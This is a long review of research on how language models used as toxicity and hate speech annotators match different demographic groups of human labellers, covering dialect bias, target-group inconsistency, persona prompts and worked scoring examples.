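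| | Match on easy posts | Match on hard posts | Easy and hard posts labelled | Overall match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap created: group A | 90% | 60% | 80 and 20 | 84% |
| Gap created: group B | 90% | 60% | 40 and 60 | 72% |
| Gap hidden: group A | 90% | 60% | 50 and 50 | 75% |
| Gap hidden: group B | 84% | 54% | 70 and 30 | 75% |

In the lower half, the model matches group B less well on both kinds of post, but the overall scores are equal because group B labelled more easy posts.

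Alipour and colleagues used race, gender and three other factors to predict when a model's label would match an annotator's. A post is difficult if its labels are spread widely over the scale. An annotator is sensitive if they rate a post as more offensive than its other annotators do. Agreement within a group is high if the annotator's label is close to the average for their own race or gender. The labels matched exactly about 60% of the time. Because this analysis uses single labels rather than averages, White annotators gain no advantage from being more numerous.

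Of the three factors, difficulty mattered most. Based on the published coefficients, a match rate of 60% on a post of average difficulty would rise to about 78% on a post one standard deviation easier and fall to about 39% on one that much harder. The model matched sensitive annotators more often, probably because developers train models to discourage offensive content. This might explain the odd result for Hispanic annotators in Social Bias Frames. Hispanic women in that dataset called so many posts offensive that a strict model would match them without reflecting their point of view.

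The controls eliminated a small lead for Hispanic over White annotators, which the confounders had probably caused. They also narrowed the gap for Asian annotators from about 4 percentage points to 3, but widened the gap for Black annotators from about 2 points to 3, which suggests that the confounders had masked part of it.

That last change may be partly an artefact. If only one Black person labels a post, that person's label is also the Black average, so their agreement with the group is perfect by definition. Lone annotators are common in small groups. The statistical model predicts that people with high agreement will match the AI more often, and when lone annotators don't, it counts the shortfall as an effect of their race. A gap of 2 to 3 points therefore seems a fair estimate, much smaller than the correlations in the table suggest.

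### Difficulty against demographics

Brown, Atreja and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics*, went further and concluded that under-representing particular groups is not a substantial concern. They collected 75,223 labels by giving three models three differently worded default prompts for each of four tasks: toxicity in the *NLPositionality* posts, toxicity in Wikipedia comments, and offensiveness and politeness in POPQUORN. Disagreement among the human annotators predicted whether a model would match a given person far better than race, gender or education did. The models leaned slightly towards White annotators on POPQUORN and towards non-White annotators on the *NLPositionality* posts. All three usually leaned the same way within a dataset, which suggests that the data caused the leaning. The estimated probabilities were between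 0.46 and 0.55, where 0.5 means no preference.

This is good evidence against a general preference for majority groups, but weaker evidence that no group is disadvantaged. Brown and colleagues merged everyone who was not White into one category, which can hide low agreement with one group inside it. On the *NLPositionality* posts, GPT-4o mini's correlation was 0.65 with Asian annotators and 0.41 with Black annotators, though the data included only about a third as many Black annotators.

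The finding about disagreement is also partly arithmetic, because any single answer matches fewer annotators on a disputed post. The finding doesn't show which group's judgments a model matches more closely when, for example, Black and White annotators disagree.

A model's judgment can depend as much on how the question is worded as on the post. In *Attribute-Based Diagnosis of LLM Alignment With Hate Speech Annotations*, Jradi, Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2026) had small and large versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 rate ten attributes of comments from the Measuring Hate Speech dataset. The models' ratings of insult and humiliation correlated strongly with people's. For respect, sentiment and hate speech, the models tended to give lower ratings to comments that people rated higher. This reversal is so uniform that the models may simply have applied some scales backwards. Combining the models'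 attribute ratings predicted the human hate speech scores better than asking the models directly for a verdict.

### When the author writes in African American English

The results so far concern the people who judge a post, but models also make more mistakes with some authors' language. African American English has its own consistent grammar, such as using "be" for habitual actions, as in "she be working". According to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), research from 2019 showed that older classifiers were up to twice as likely to label tweets in this dialect offensive. A second study that year found bias in the same direction in classifiers trained on five Twitter datasets.

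Okpala and Cheng (2025), in *Large Language Model Annotation Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, tested whether the problem remains when language models supply the labels. They had models including GPT-4 and Llama-3 label seven hate speech datasets, trained classifiers on each set of labels, and tested them on tweets in African American English and standard American English. The classifiers put the African American English tweets into categories such as hate, offensive or abuse more often, and had a higher false positive rate on them. A company that uses a large model to label training data could therefore pass that model's bias on to a smaller model, even one that works without prompts.

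Okpala and Cheng then added information about dialect to the labelling prompt, and the share of African American English tweets in the negative categories went up. The 2019 research found the opposite effect in people, as annotators who knew that a tweet was in African American English were significantly less likely to call it offensive. Okpala and Cheng's result doesn't transfer directly to persona prompts, which add information about the reader rather than the author.

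Comparing how often a classifier flags tweets in two dialects is complicated because the tweets also differ in topic. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, avoided this problem by writing 20 messages in both dialects with identical content. Nineteen models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, judged each version up to 50 times. On average, they labeled the African American English version toxic 9.1 percentage points more often, and 18 of the 19 models showed a difference in that direction. All 19 labeled it angry more often, by an average of 15.3 points. Twenty pairs is a small sample, and Törnberg produced the dialect versions by applying a list of grammatical features, so they may sound less natural than real posts. But because the content was the same, the dialect must have caused the difference.

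Whether such a flag counts as an error again depends on the reference labels. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) examined emotion detection in 875 tweets from the Los Angeles area. For tweets with many features of African American English, the reference labels came only from African American annotators fluent in the dialect. Against these labels, SpanEmo, a popular emotion model, had a false positive rate for anger of 25% on general American English and 60% on African American English. Annotators who don't know the dialect might hear anger in the same tweets, and under their labels many of these false positives would count as correct.

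### When the same sentence names a different group

Models can also treat a post differently depending on whom it attacks. Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, tested this with sentences built from templates. Each hateful sentence combined "all" or "some", one of 125 groups, one of 55 hateful phrases and, in most cases, a call to exclude or harm the group. Because every group appeared with the same phrases, the researchers could compare scores for sentences that differed only in their target. The groups included 13 terms for disabled people, whom the main persona studies leave out. The researchers also added positive and neutral sentences, for a total of more than 1.3 million.

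Seven systems scored the sentences from 0 to 1: Perspective API, moderation services from OpenAI and Mistral, and the general models GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Mistral Large. The average score for the hateful sentences ranged from 0.51 on Perspective API to 0.94 on Mistral's moderation service. The table gives the average across all seven systems for some target categories.

| Target category | Average score |
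|---|---|
| Sexual orientation | 0.82 |
| Race | 0.79 |
| Gender | 0.77 |
| Religion | 0.74 |
| Disability | 0.72 |
| Class | 0.58 |
| Education | 0.56 |
| Interest groups | 0.50 |

Some of this spread is defensible. Many definitions of hate speech cover race and religion but not education or hobbies, and Fasching and Lelkes deliberately gave the general models no definition. Their list of groups also mixes neutral names with slurs, which raises the averages for categories with many slurs. Disagreement between systems about the same group is harder to defend. Hateful sentences about Christians averaged 0.97 on Mistral's moderation service and 0.59 on Perspective API. For "woke people", averages ranged from 0.94 on Mistral's service to 0.42 on OpenAI's.

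The systems also differ in the score at which they flag a sentence. Mistral's service flagged everything above about 0.63 and OpenAI's everything above about 0.40, whichever group the sentence named. The general models had no fixed cut-off. Mistral Large began to flag sentences about Christians at around 0.4 and about Asians at around 0.5. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o flagged nearly every sentence that contained certain slurs, whatever the score.

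The hateful templates have no human labels, so these differences show that the systems score them inconsistently, but not which system is right. The positive sentences come closer to testing for errors. Most systems gave positive sentences without slurs average scores below 0.02, but Perspective API and Mistral's service averaged around 0.1. Perspective API gave 0.60 to positive sentences about "stupid people", apparently because of the word "stupid". When a positive sentence contained a slur against Black people, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored it between 0.86 and 1.00, and OpenAI's service scored it between 0.02 and 0.14. Someone who reclaims a slur could therefore have a post removed under Claude 3.5 Sonnet but not under OpenAI's service.

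### What "neutral" could mean

Pei and Jurgens argue that when groups of annotators differ on subjective tasks, the differences are valid views rather than mistakes. If so, a model that gives one answer per post has to depart from somebody's view whenever groups disagree, even if the prompt names no identity. "Neutral" can then mean several incompatible things, so the default prompt can't simply be treated as a neutral baseline for comparing personas.

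One standard for a model's judgments is that they are as good as a typical annotator's. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, turn this into a statistical test. They draw small panels of human labels, replace one label in each panel with the model's, and check whether agreement within the panels falls by more than a small margin. They applied the test to the 350 chatbot conversations described in *DICES Dataset* (2023), each rated for safety by 123 people whose race, gender and age group are on record. Four models passed as stand-ins for the whole pool of raters, but only one passed within every demographic group. The other three failed for Latinx raters.

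Neutrality could instead mean matching every group equally well, which can conflict with matching the pooled annotators. Suppose group A makes up 80% of annotators and group B 20%, and they disagree on 20 of 100 posts. A model that always gives group A's answer matches 100% of A's labels and 80% of B's, or 96% of all labels. A model that gives each group's answer on half of the disputed posts matches 90% of each group's labels, and so 90% of all labels. The second model is fairer by this standard, but an evaluation that pools the annotators would rank it lower.

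Third, a system could give the same verdict whichever group a sentence names. That would remove the differences that Fasching and Lelkes measured, but the system would then have to treat contempt for an ethnic minority and contempt for a hobby as equally hateful, contrary to UNESCO's definition.

When a prompt names no identity, the model's training and the people who supplied the reference labels determine whose view of toxicity counts. To find out whether a persona helps Black women, for example, researchers need to compare the model's errors with and without the persona on labels from Black women, because the default model's overall score mostly reflects how well it matches everyone else.

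## How much a one-line identity prompt changes the labels

Adding an identity to a prompt may make a model stricter or more lenient under every persona, because the prompt now asks about a person. The labels may also depend on which person the prompt names, and only this second change is an effect of the identity. In most tests that effect is small, although a few combinations of persona and target group produce large shifts.

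### How many labels move

An early study, *Sensitivity, Performance, Robustness* (Beck, Schuff and colleagues, 2023), compared the labels 17 models gave with and without a profile combining gender, race, age, education and politics. In extreme cases, more than 80% of the labels changed, but those cases came from Dolly-V2, a small open model that mostly labelled no better than chance. A model that is close to guessing will change many answers after any edit to the prompt. The labels also changed most on two datasets with five-point scales, which leave more room for change than a yes-or-no question. No post changed its label in every model.

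Giorgi and colleagues later tested four open models on the 11,810 posts in the Measuring Hate Speech dataset whose human annotators had disagreed. They calculated Cohen's kappa between each model's answers with and without a persona, so a lower kappa means a larger effect. Kappa was 0.91 for Starling, 0.88 for Llama 3, 0.79 for Phi-3 and 0.72 for SOLAR. If a model answered only yes or no and flagged half the posts, a kappa of 0.72 would mean that the persona changed 14% of its labels, and 0.91 would mean less than 5%. The share is probably lower across all posts, since annotators had disagreed about these.

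The personas in this test were much longer than one line, listing the annotator's gender, transgender status, sexuality, race, religion, education, income, ideology and age. When Giorgi and colleagues gave SOLAR just one of these attributes, its kappa rose to 0.81, so a one-line identity changed the labels less.

### Measuring the direction of a difference

To compare personas with each other, Giorgi and colleagues had SOLAR redo all 135,556 labels in the dataset. For each label, they gave the model the original annotator's attributes and asked it to judge the same post.

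They then took one group at a time, such as Christians, and one target, such as bisexual people. They paired each Christian's label on a post about bisexual people with each non-Christian's label on the same post. The table illustrates this with invented numbers for 1,000 such pairs.

| | Others: not hate | Others: maybe | Others: hate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group: not hate | 520 | 20 | 100 |
| Group: maybe | 10 | 30 | 20 |
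| Group: hate | 40 | 10 | 250 |

The two sides agree on the diagonal. Below it, the group's label is stricter than the other person's (10 + 40 + 10 = 60 pairs). Above it, the group's label is milder (20 + 100 + 20 = 140 pairs). If *S* is the number of stricter labels, *M* the number of milder ones and *N* the number of pairs, the two measures are

bias intensity = (*S* − *M*) / (*S* + *M*) = (60 − 140) / 200 = −0.40

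bias prevalence = (*S* + *M*) / *N* = 200 / 1,000 = 0.20

Bias intensity runs from −1, where the group is milder in every disagreement, to +1, where it is always stricter. Bias prevalence is the share of pairs that disagree, not the share of posts that are toxic. Neither measure depends on which side is right. In this example, the two sides disagree on about a fifth of the pairs, and the group is milder in 70% of those disagreements. An intensity of −0.9 means little if the sides disagree on only one pair in a hundred.

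### 65 differences against 900

Giorgi and colleagues repeated this for 1,950 combinations of annotator group and target, once with the human labels and once with SOLAR's. The difference between the group and everyone else was statistically significant in 900 combinations (46%) for the human annotators and 65 (3%) for SOLAR's personas. Both counts cover the same posts and the same number of labels, so a shortage of data can't explain the gap.

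The counts are less reliable than the contrast between them. Posts have 3.5 labels on average, but the standard deviation is 27, so a few posts must have a great many. A post with 100 labels can yield up to 2,500 pairs, while one with four labels can yield at most four pairs, so a small number of posts may dominate the results for both people and personas.

Some of the 65 differences were very large. The last two columns of the table follow from the published intensity and prevalence.

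| Persona | Target of the post | Bias intensity | Bias prevalence | Pairs where the persona was milder | Pairs where it was stricter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christian | Bisexual people | −0.84 | 0.27 | 25% | 2% |
| Straight | Men | −0.91 | 0.26 | 25% | 1% |
| Bisexual | Men | 0.91 | 0.27 | 1% | 26% |
| Gay | Men | 0.89 | 0.23 | 1% | 22% |

A platform that used the Christian personas would therefore leave up a lot of material about bisexual people that the other personas would have flagged. The word "Christian" may not be the only cause. Each persona included all of its annotator's attributes, and Christian annotators may have differed from the others in age, ideology or sexuality. To isolate the effect of religion, a researcher would have to change only the religion line and keep the other eight.

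The direction of the model's differences also had little to do with the direction among people. In 36 combinations, both the human annotators and the personas differed significantly from the rest of their pool. Across these, human and model bias intensity had a correlation of −0.105. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.42 to 0.23, which rules out a close match but not a weak one. The other three models gave similar correlations, between −0.137 and 0.108. In one of the few clear matches, both real and simulated men were stricter than others about hate against gay people. Bias prevalence correlated moderately, at 0.49, so the personas tended to disagree about the same combinations that divided people, but often in a different direction.

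### One attribute, three attributes, eight

In 63% of the experiments by Beck and colleagues, a full demographic profile changed more labels than any single attribute did. *Demographic Prompting at Scale* tested whether such changes bring a model's labels closer to the human labels. It tried every combination of the attributes recorded in five datasets, which for toxicity meant 255 combinations of eight attributes. It used five open models of 3 to 12 billion parameters and measured agreement with a version of Cohen's kappa that gives partial credit for near misses on a five-point scale.

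The table gives the toxicity results. An asterisk marks a significant improvement over the prompt without attributes, and a dagger marks a significant decline. The averages are calculated from the eight published single-attribute scores and were not tested for significance.

| Model | No attributes | Gender alone | Race alone | Average of the eight single attributes | Best combination | All eight |
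|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.230 | 0.191† | 0.195† | 0.223 | 0.271* (importance of religion) | 0.231 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.275 | 0.249† | 0.289 | 0.251 | 0.299* (LGBTQ status, race) | 0.258 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.157 | 0.141 | 0.172 | 0.189 | 0.294* (age, LGBTQ status, importance of religion) | 0.240* |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 0.100 | 0.068† | 0.064† | 0.064 | None better than no attributes | 0.072† |
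| Mistral 7B | 0.276 | 0.263 | 0.267 | 0.268 | 0.323* (LGBTQ status, politics) | 0.271 |

Neither race alone nor gender alone significantly improved any model, and each made some models worse. A randomly chosen attribute would have lowered the expected score of every model except Qwen.

The best combination's score is also inflated, because it is the highest of 255 and chance alone will raise some of them. The same problem affects the study's main conclusion, that agreement peaks at one to three attributes and then declines. There are 56 ways to choose three of the eight attributes, so three-attribute combinations had 56 chances to produce the top score, while the full set had one. Some of the decline is probably still real, because none of the 70 four-attribute combinations was the best for any model on toxicity. Compared with using no attributes, using all eight significantly reduced agreement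 only for DeepSeek and significantly increased it for Qwen.

Attributes helped less often outside toxicity. The next table shows how many attributes each model's best prompt contained, where 0 means the model did best without any.

| Task (attributes available) | Gemma | Llama | Qwen | DeepSeek | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity (8) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Sentiment (9) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 0 |
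| Politeness (5) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Offensiveness (5) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Emotion (7) | 0 | 4 or 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In 12 of the 25 cases, the best prompt named no attributes. Some of the gains from naming them were tiny, such as Mistral's rise from 0.243 to 0.246 on offensiveness. Naming attributes could also lower scores a lot. Adding race cut DeepSeek's score on politeness from 0.244 to 0.101. On emotion, where the model has to name the feeling a person described, Gemma's accuracy fell from 73% to 42% when the prompt gave the person's field of study.

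### Why toxicity gained

*Demographic Prompting at Scale* explains the difference between tasks by what it calls directional coherence. For each group, the researchers trained a simple classifier to learn how strongly each word predicts a high rating. They then checked whether the groups ranked the 200 most influential words in a similar order. On toxicity, the average correlation between groups was 0.25 for race and 0.21 for LGBTQ status, so different groups tended to react to the same words. For gender on offensiveness it was −0.18, so words that raised women's ratings tended to lower men's. The researchers argue that a model can use an attribute only if words shift the ratings of its groups in the same direction.

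Several of the study's own results fit the argument poorly. Race had the highest coherence of the attributes discussed for toxicity, but naming race alone didn't significantly improve any model. The importance of religion had a coherence of about zero, yet naming it gave Gemma its best score and significantly helped Qwen. It is also unclear why coherence should help, since naming a group tells the model very little if all groups react to the same words in the same way.

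A simpler explanation for part of the pattern is that the toxicity dataset recorded more useful attributes. Almost all the best toxicity prompts include LGBTQ status, politics and the importance of religion, which the offensiveness and politeness datasets lack. All three datasets include age, education, gender and race. Used alone, these four attributes produced only one significant improvement on toxicity, for Qwen with education. Toxicity may be no easier to steer than offensiveness when the prompts use the same attributes.

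The gains may also have come from a general change in strictness. When the prompt included LGBTQ status, Llama's share of exactly correct labels rose from 30% to 46% and Qwen's from 21% to 39%. Accuracy averaged equally over the five labels barely moved, from 27% to 26% for Llama and from 24% to 26% for Qwen. The same pattern would appear if the models chose the most common label, "not at all toxic", more often. That label makes up 52% of the data, and 82% of the annotators are heterosexual, so the added line usually described a heterosexual person. A model that rates too harshly would score better after any edit that made it milder, whether or not it used the information about the person.

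### Steady accuracy, shifting errors

A persona can change a model's strictness without changing its accuracy. Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025), in *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*, tested this with political personas. They gave six models 200,000 short descriptions of invented people and had each model take the 62-question Political Compass Test as each person. The test places people on two scales, economic left to right and authoritarian to libertarian. For each model, they kept the most extreme personas, including 100 from each corner of the compass, and had the model judge the same posts under every one.

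When the three text models were given personas, their average accuracy on 10,000 statements rose by about one percentage point or less. The table compares two opposite corners for the largest model, Llama 3.1 70B. The last two rows can be calculated from the others.

| | Authoritarian right | Libertarian left |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 78.9% | 77.9% |
| Precision | 51.1% | 49.5% |
| Recall | 73.8% | 83.5% |
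| Statements flagged | 31.5% | 36.7% |
| Hateful statements missed, out of 10,000 | about 570 | about 360 |
| Harmless statements flagged, out of 10,000 | about 1,540 | about 1,850 |

The left-libertarian personas caught about 210 more hateful statements, which lowered the false negative rate from 26% to 17%. They also wrongly flagged about 310 more harmless statements, which raised the false positive rate from 20% to 24%. Accuracy fell by only one point because these changes nearly canceled out. In the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, the gap in recall was only about 3 points.

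With personas, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, one of three models that judged memes, fell from 64% to 57%, and the model flagged only 3% to 6% of the memes.

Personas changed the labels much more when the posts attacked political groups. All 688 of those posts were hateful according to the reference labels, and Llama 3.1 8B flagged 60% of them under left-wing personas and 43% under right-wing ones. Civelli and colleagues also report that at least one persona dissented on 41% to 48% of the general statements. With 400 personas, that share can be high even when dissent is rare. If each persona had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of departing from the rest on a given statement, about a third of statements would have a dissenter.

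These personas came from the extremes of the political compass, so the gaps are probably larger than typical personas would produce.

### Telling identity from wording

Rewording a prompt without changing its meaning also changes models' labels. When Beck and colleagues rephrased their instruction without adding a profile, InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, changed 19% of its toxicity labels on the five-point scale. When they removed the instruction and left little more than the text to be labeled, it changed 33%. For OPT-IML, an open model from Meta, the figures were 13% and 82%.

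The wording around a persona can matter as much as the persona's length. When Giorgi and colleagues simplified the task instructions but kept all nine attributes, SOLAR's agreement with its own no-persona answers rose from a kappa of 0.72 to 0.82. Cutting the persona to one attribute had almost the same effect. Masud, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Hate Personified*, likewise found that the way a prompt expresses a persona affected the labels of GPT-3.5 and Flan-T5-XXL, an open model from Google. No combination of persona and model was sensitive to hate against every group. The models also reacted to cues unrelated to identity, such as an invented percentage of people who had called the post hateful.

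Two kinds of control can separate the effect of identity from the effect of wording. Paraphrases show how much the labels change when only the phrasing changes. Irrelevant attributes, such as a birth month, show how much the labels change when the prompt describes a person but gives no useful information. The table uses invented numbers to show how many of the same 1,000 posts a model flags under each of nine prompts.

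| | "a person" | "a person born in March" | "a Black woman" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording 1 | 410 | 414 | 436 |
| Wording 2 | 468 | 461 | 489 |
| Wording 3 | 352 | 358 | 381 |

The identity effect, which is the third column minus the first in each row, is 26, 21 and 29 posts, or about 25 on average. The birth month changes the count by 4, −7 and 6, so the identity effect is larger than the noise. But if a researcher had used wording 3 for the neutral prompt and wording 2 for the persona, the number of flags would have risen from 352 to 489, and 116 of those 137 extra flags would have come from the wording.

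The researcher should also count how many individual labels change, because flips in opposite directions cancel out in the totals. Running the same prompt twice is a further check, since many models' answers vary slightly between runs.

Studies apply these controls unevenly. The 65 differences that Giorgi and colleagues found don't have this problem, because all the personas shared one template and only the attributes varied. The comparison between corners of the political compass mostly avoids it too, although the descriptions also differed in occupation and other details. *Demographic Prompting at Scale* averages over three phrasings of each prompt, which makes a fluke from one phrasing less likely. But its prompts without attributes ask the model to rate a text, while its persona prompts ask how a certain person would rate it. Adding a prompt that asked how "a person" would rate the text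 would have shown how much of each gain or loss came from this change of question.

Experiments by Schäfer and colleagues with zodiac signs and house numbers showed that it is hard for an identity prompt to shift labels more than an irrelevant attribute does. If a zodiac sign can shift the labels as much as a race or gender prompt does, the shift is poor evidence that the model has taken race or gender into account at all.

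### Frontier models

The models in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier, and most are small. Two 2026 studies come closer to the current frontier, but neither has a frontier model label toxic posts under a race or gender persona. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026) describes runs from October in which four Claude models, including Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, answered survey questions about people's motives under 200 personas per condition.

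In *From Fallback to Frontline*, Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) asked models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4, what percentage of women, men or non-binary people would find each of 120 comments toxic. The models therefore estimated how a whole group would answer, whereas a model given a persona prompt answers as one person.

Prompt wording still affected the estimates. Adding three worked examples made GPT-5.1's estimates worse. With gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, a more detailed prompt could turn underestimates into overestimates or the reverse. Letting a model reason before it answered sometimes increased its errors, especially for non-binary people. In their written reasoning, the models drifted from predicting what people would say to applying the definition of toxicity themselves, which may explain the increase. If a model did the same under a persona prompt, the identity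 would be irrelevant, because the definition is the same for everyone.

The estimates were often good. For women, one answer from a model was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's labels. But a model can do well on this measure by predicting what people in general think. Amin and colleagues also tested how well the models predicted which comments men and non-binary people would judge differently, and most models did significantly worse than human volunteers.

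## Whether the prompt moves the model towards the named group

A persona that changes a model's ratings may move them towards or away from those of the group it names. In September 2026, Occhipinti and colleagues measured the direction of this change in 23 open models. In models trained to follow instructions, personas on average moved the ratings closer to those of White annotators and men, and further from those of Black annotators, Asian annotators and women. The moves away were largest for ratings of offensiveness.

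### From a profile to a score

Developers create a base model by training it only to continue text. Training it further to follow instructions and give answers people prefer produces an instruction-tuned model, the kind chatbots use. The study covers 11 base models, their 11 tuned versions and one more tuned model. The models come from five families (Gemma 3, Llama 3.1, Ministral 3, OLMo 3 and Qwen 3) and have 4 to 70 billion parameters.

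The models rated how offensive Reddit comments are, how polite emails are and how intimate tweets are, each on a five-point scale. The human ratings come from DEMO, which Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) assembled for *Beyond Demographics*. A persona prompt opens with a profile, such as "In terms of race or ethnicity, you are White", followed by the question that the human annotators answered, the text and five options from A to E. Each profile names one or two of four attributes: gender, age, race and education. The default prompt omits only the profile, so both prompts contain the same question, unlike those in several earlier studies.

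The researchers recorded the probability that each model gave to each letter, rather than letting it write an answer. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) had done the same with opinion polls in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* The probabilities give a distribution over the five options, which can be compared with the distribution of ratings from a group's members.

The measure of fit, also taken from Santurkar's work, is based on the Earth Mover's Distance. If the model's probabilities are five piles of earth, the distance is the least work needed to turn them into the group's piles, where moving all the earth by one option counts as 1. Let *P*ₖ be the share of the model's probability on the first *k* options and *Q*ₖ the share of the group's ratings there. Then

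EMD = |*P*₁ − *Q*₁| + |*P*₂ − *Q*₂| + |*P*₃ − *Q*₃| + |*P*₄ − *Q*₄|

*s* = 1 − EMD / 4

The distance can't exceed 4, so *s* runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is a perfect match. The effect of a profile is

Δ*s* = *s* with the profile − *s* without it

with both scores measured against the same group. A Δ*s* of −0.05 is as large as the loss from moving 20% of the probability one option further from the group's ratings.

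### One comment worked by hand

Four men and four women rated the comment about old men telling women what to do with their bodies. The table shows their ratings and the probabilities from Llama 3.1 70B. A means "not offensive at all" and E means "very offensive".

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four men | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Four women | 50% | 0% | 25% | 0% | 25% |
| Model, no profile | 0% | 7% | 40% | 52% | 1% |
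| Model, man profile | 12% | 46% | 28% | 13% | 1% |
| Model, woman profile | 84% | 13% | 2% | 1% | 0% |

For the men, the running totals over the first four options are 0, 0.50, 1 and 1. Under the man profile, the model's totals are 0.12, 0.58, 0.86 and 0.99. The absolute differences add up to 0.35, so *s* is 1 − 0.35/4, or 0.91. The other scores follow the same way.

| Ratings compared | Sum of the four differences | *s* |
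|---|---|---|
| Men and no profile | 0 + 0.43 + 0.53 + 0.01 = 0.97 | 0.76 |
| Men and man profile | 0.12 + 0.08 + 0.14 + 0.01 = 0.35 | 0.91 |
| Women and no profile | 0.50 + 0.43 + 0.28 + 0.24 = 1.45 | 0.64 |
| Women and woman profile | 0.34 + 0.47 + 0.24 + 0.25 = 1.30 | 0.67 |

Both profiles helped here, with a Δ*s* of about 0.15 for men and 0.04 for women. If A counts as 0 and E as 1, the men and the women both gave the comment an average of 0.375. The model's average was 0.62 without a profile, 0.36 as a man and 0.05 as a woman, so the woman profile left it further from the women's average than it was without a profile. The women were divided, while the model answering as a woman was nearly certain that the comment was harmless, but *s* still rose because two of the four women had chosen A.

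The score also favours models that spread their probabilities widely. A model that put 20% on every option, whatever the comment, would score 0.78 against these men and 0.85 against these women, the latter well above Llama's score with the woman profile. Any comparison between models therefore has to allow for differences in spread.

### Where the models start

Without a profile, the models matched White and college-educated annotators best, in line with most earlier work on default answers. The average gap in *s* between White and Black annotators was 0.089 for base models and 0.047 for tuned ones. The gap between men and women was less than 0.01. Base models were generally closest to the oldest annotators, while most tuned models were closest to the youngest. Tuning therefore seems to change whose ratings a model resembles by default.

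These defaults are weaker on offensiveness alone. The White–Black gap in tuned models averaged only 0.023, and three of the 12 didn't match White annotators better than Black annotators. Nine of the 12 were closest to people with a high-school education or less, rather than to college graduates.

When the researchers evened out the number of ratings per group, the gaps in base models shrank a lot and a few reversed. In tuned models the racial gaps shrank too, but every model still matched White annotators best.

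### What the profile changed

Adding a profile improved the match for 10 of the 11 base models, by an average of 0.014, and the average effect was positive for every group. Among the 12 tuned models, it improved the match for five, worsened it for five and made no difference for two.

The average for tuned models is near zero because profiles had opposite effects for different groups. Across the three tasks, profiles moved the models closer to White annotators, men, and people with a high-school education or a college degree. They moved the models further from Asian annotators, women, people with graduate degrees and, most of all, Black annotators (Δ*s* = −0.033). Occhipinti and colleagues summarize this as helping majority groups and hurting minority groups, but the education results don't fit that description well, because people with graduate degrees generally aren't disadvantaged. For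 combined profiles, Δ*s* was +0.009 for White men, −0.019 for Black men and −0.036 for Black women.

Most of the harm occurred on offensiveness, where Δ*s* was −0.035 for Asian annotators and for women, −0.074 for Black annotators, and −0.087 for Black women, the largest effect in the study. The loss for Black annotators was about three times the default gap of 0.023 that a persona might be meant to close. On intimacy, the only reliable loss was for Black annotators (−0.018), and on politeness no minority profile did harm.

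Larger models were no better at using a profile. Size strongly predicted how well tuned models matched people in general, with a correlation of 0.85 between *s* and the logarithm of the parameter count. Across all 23 models, the correlation between size and Δ*s* was 0.016. In this range, size helped models judge the text, which improves their match with everyone, but it did not help them capture how one group differs from the rest.

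Older results on the same comments and emails are less clear. Sun, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Sociodemographic Prompting is Not Yet an Effective Approach for Simulating Subjective Judgments*, asked nine models questions such as how offensive a White person would find a text, and compared the answers with each group's average rating. Naming the group helped GPT-3.5 predict Black participants' offensiveness ratings but had no effect on GPT-4, and it made both models worse at predicting Black participants' politeness ratings. In *Demographic Prompting at Scale*, race was the only attribute that sometimes improved agreement on offensiveness. That study measured agreement across all annotators together, and White annotators supplied about four fifths of the ratings. Adding race to the prompt could therefore raise overall agreement while lowering agreement with Black annotators.

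### Too strict to begin with

To find out why profiles did harm, Occhipinti and colleagues compared how far a group's average rating lies from the average of all annotators with how far the group's profile moved the models' ratings, both on the scale from 0 to 1. If a model started at the human average, a perfect persona would make the two distances roughly equal.

| Group | Offensiveness: people | Base models | Tuned models | Politeness: people | Base models | Tuned models |
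|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | −0.018 | −0.070 | −0.026 | −0.001 | +0.054 | +0.051 |
| Black | +0.052 | +0.005 | +0.080 | +0.028 | +0.022 | +0.003 |
| Asian | −0.003 | −0.031 | +0.010 | −0.027 | +0.047 | +0.029 |
| Men | +0.006 | −0.044 | −0.004 | +0.005 | +0.027 | +0.020 |
| Women | +0.003 | −0.026 | +0.039 | +0.001 | +0.029 | +0.009 |

Black annotators rated comments 0.052 above the average, and their profile raised the tuned models' ratings by 0.080, about 1.5 times that difference. The match more likely worsened because the models' ratings were already high than because of this exaggeration alone. A model that started at the human average would have moved closer to Black annotators, from 0.052 too low without the profile to 0.028 too high with it.

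Black men rated comments 0.061 above the average, and prompting with their profile raised the models' ratings by almost the same amount, 0.063, but the tuned models' match with Black men on offensiveness still fell.

Occhipinti and colleagues also explain that the profiles tended to raise tuned models' ratings, moving them away from the human ratings. Tuned models therefore seem to have rated comments as more offensive than Black annotators did even before the prompt named a group. This fits Yang and colleagues' finding that models over-flag under every persona. If a platform turned such ratings into flags, a Black persona would probably add false positives rather than catch abuse that the default prompt missed.

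Across models and profiles, the correlation between the rise in the offensiveness rating and Δ*s* was −0.93. It was almost as strong (−0.92) when the researchers compared only models with the same profile. Base models rated comments too harshly, but most profiles lowered the ratings, which improved the match.

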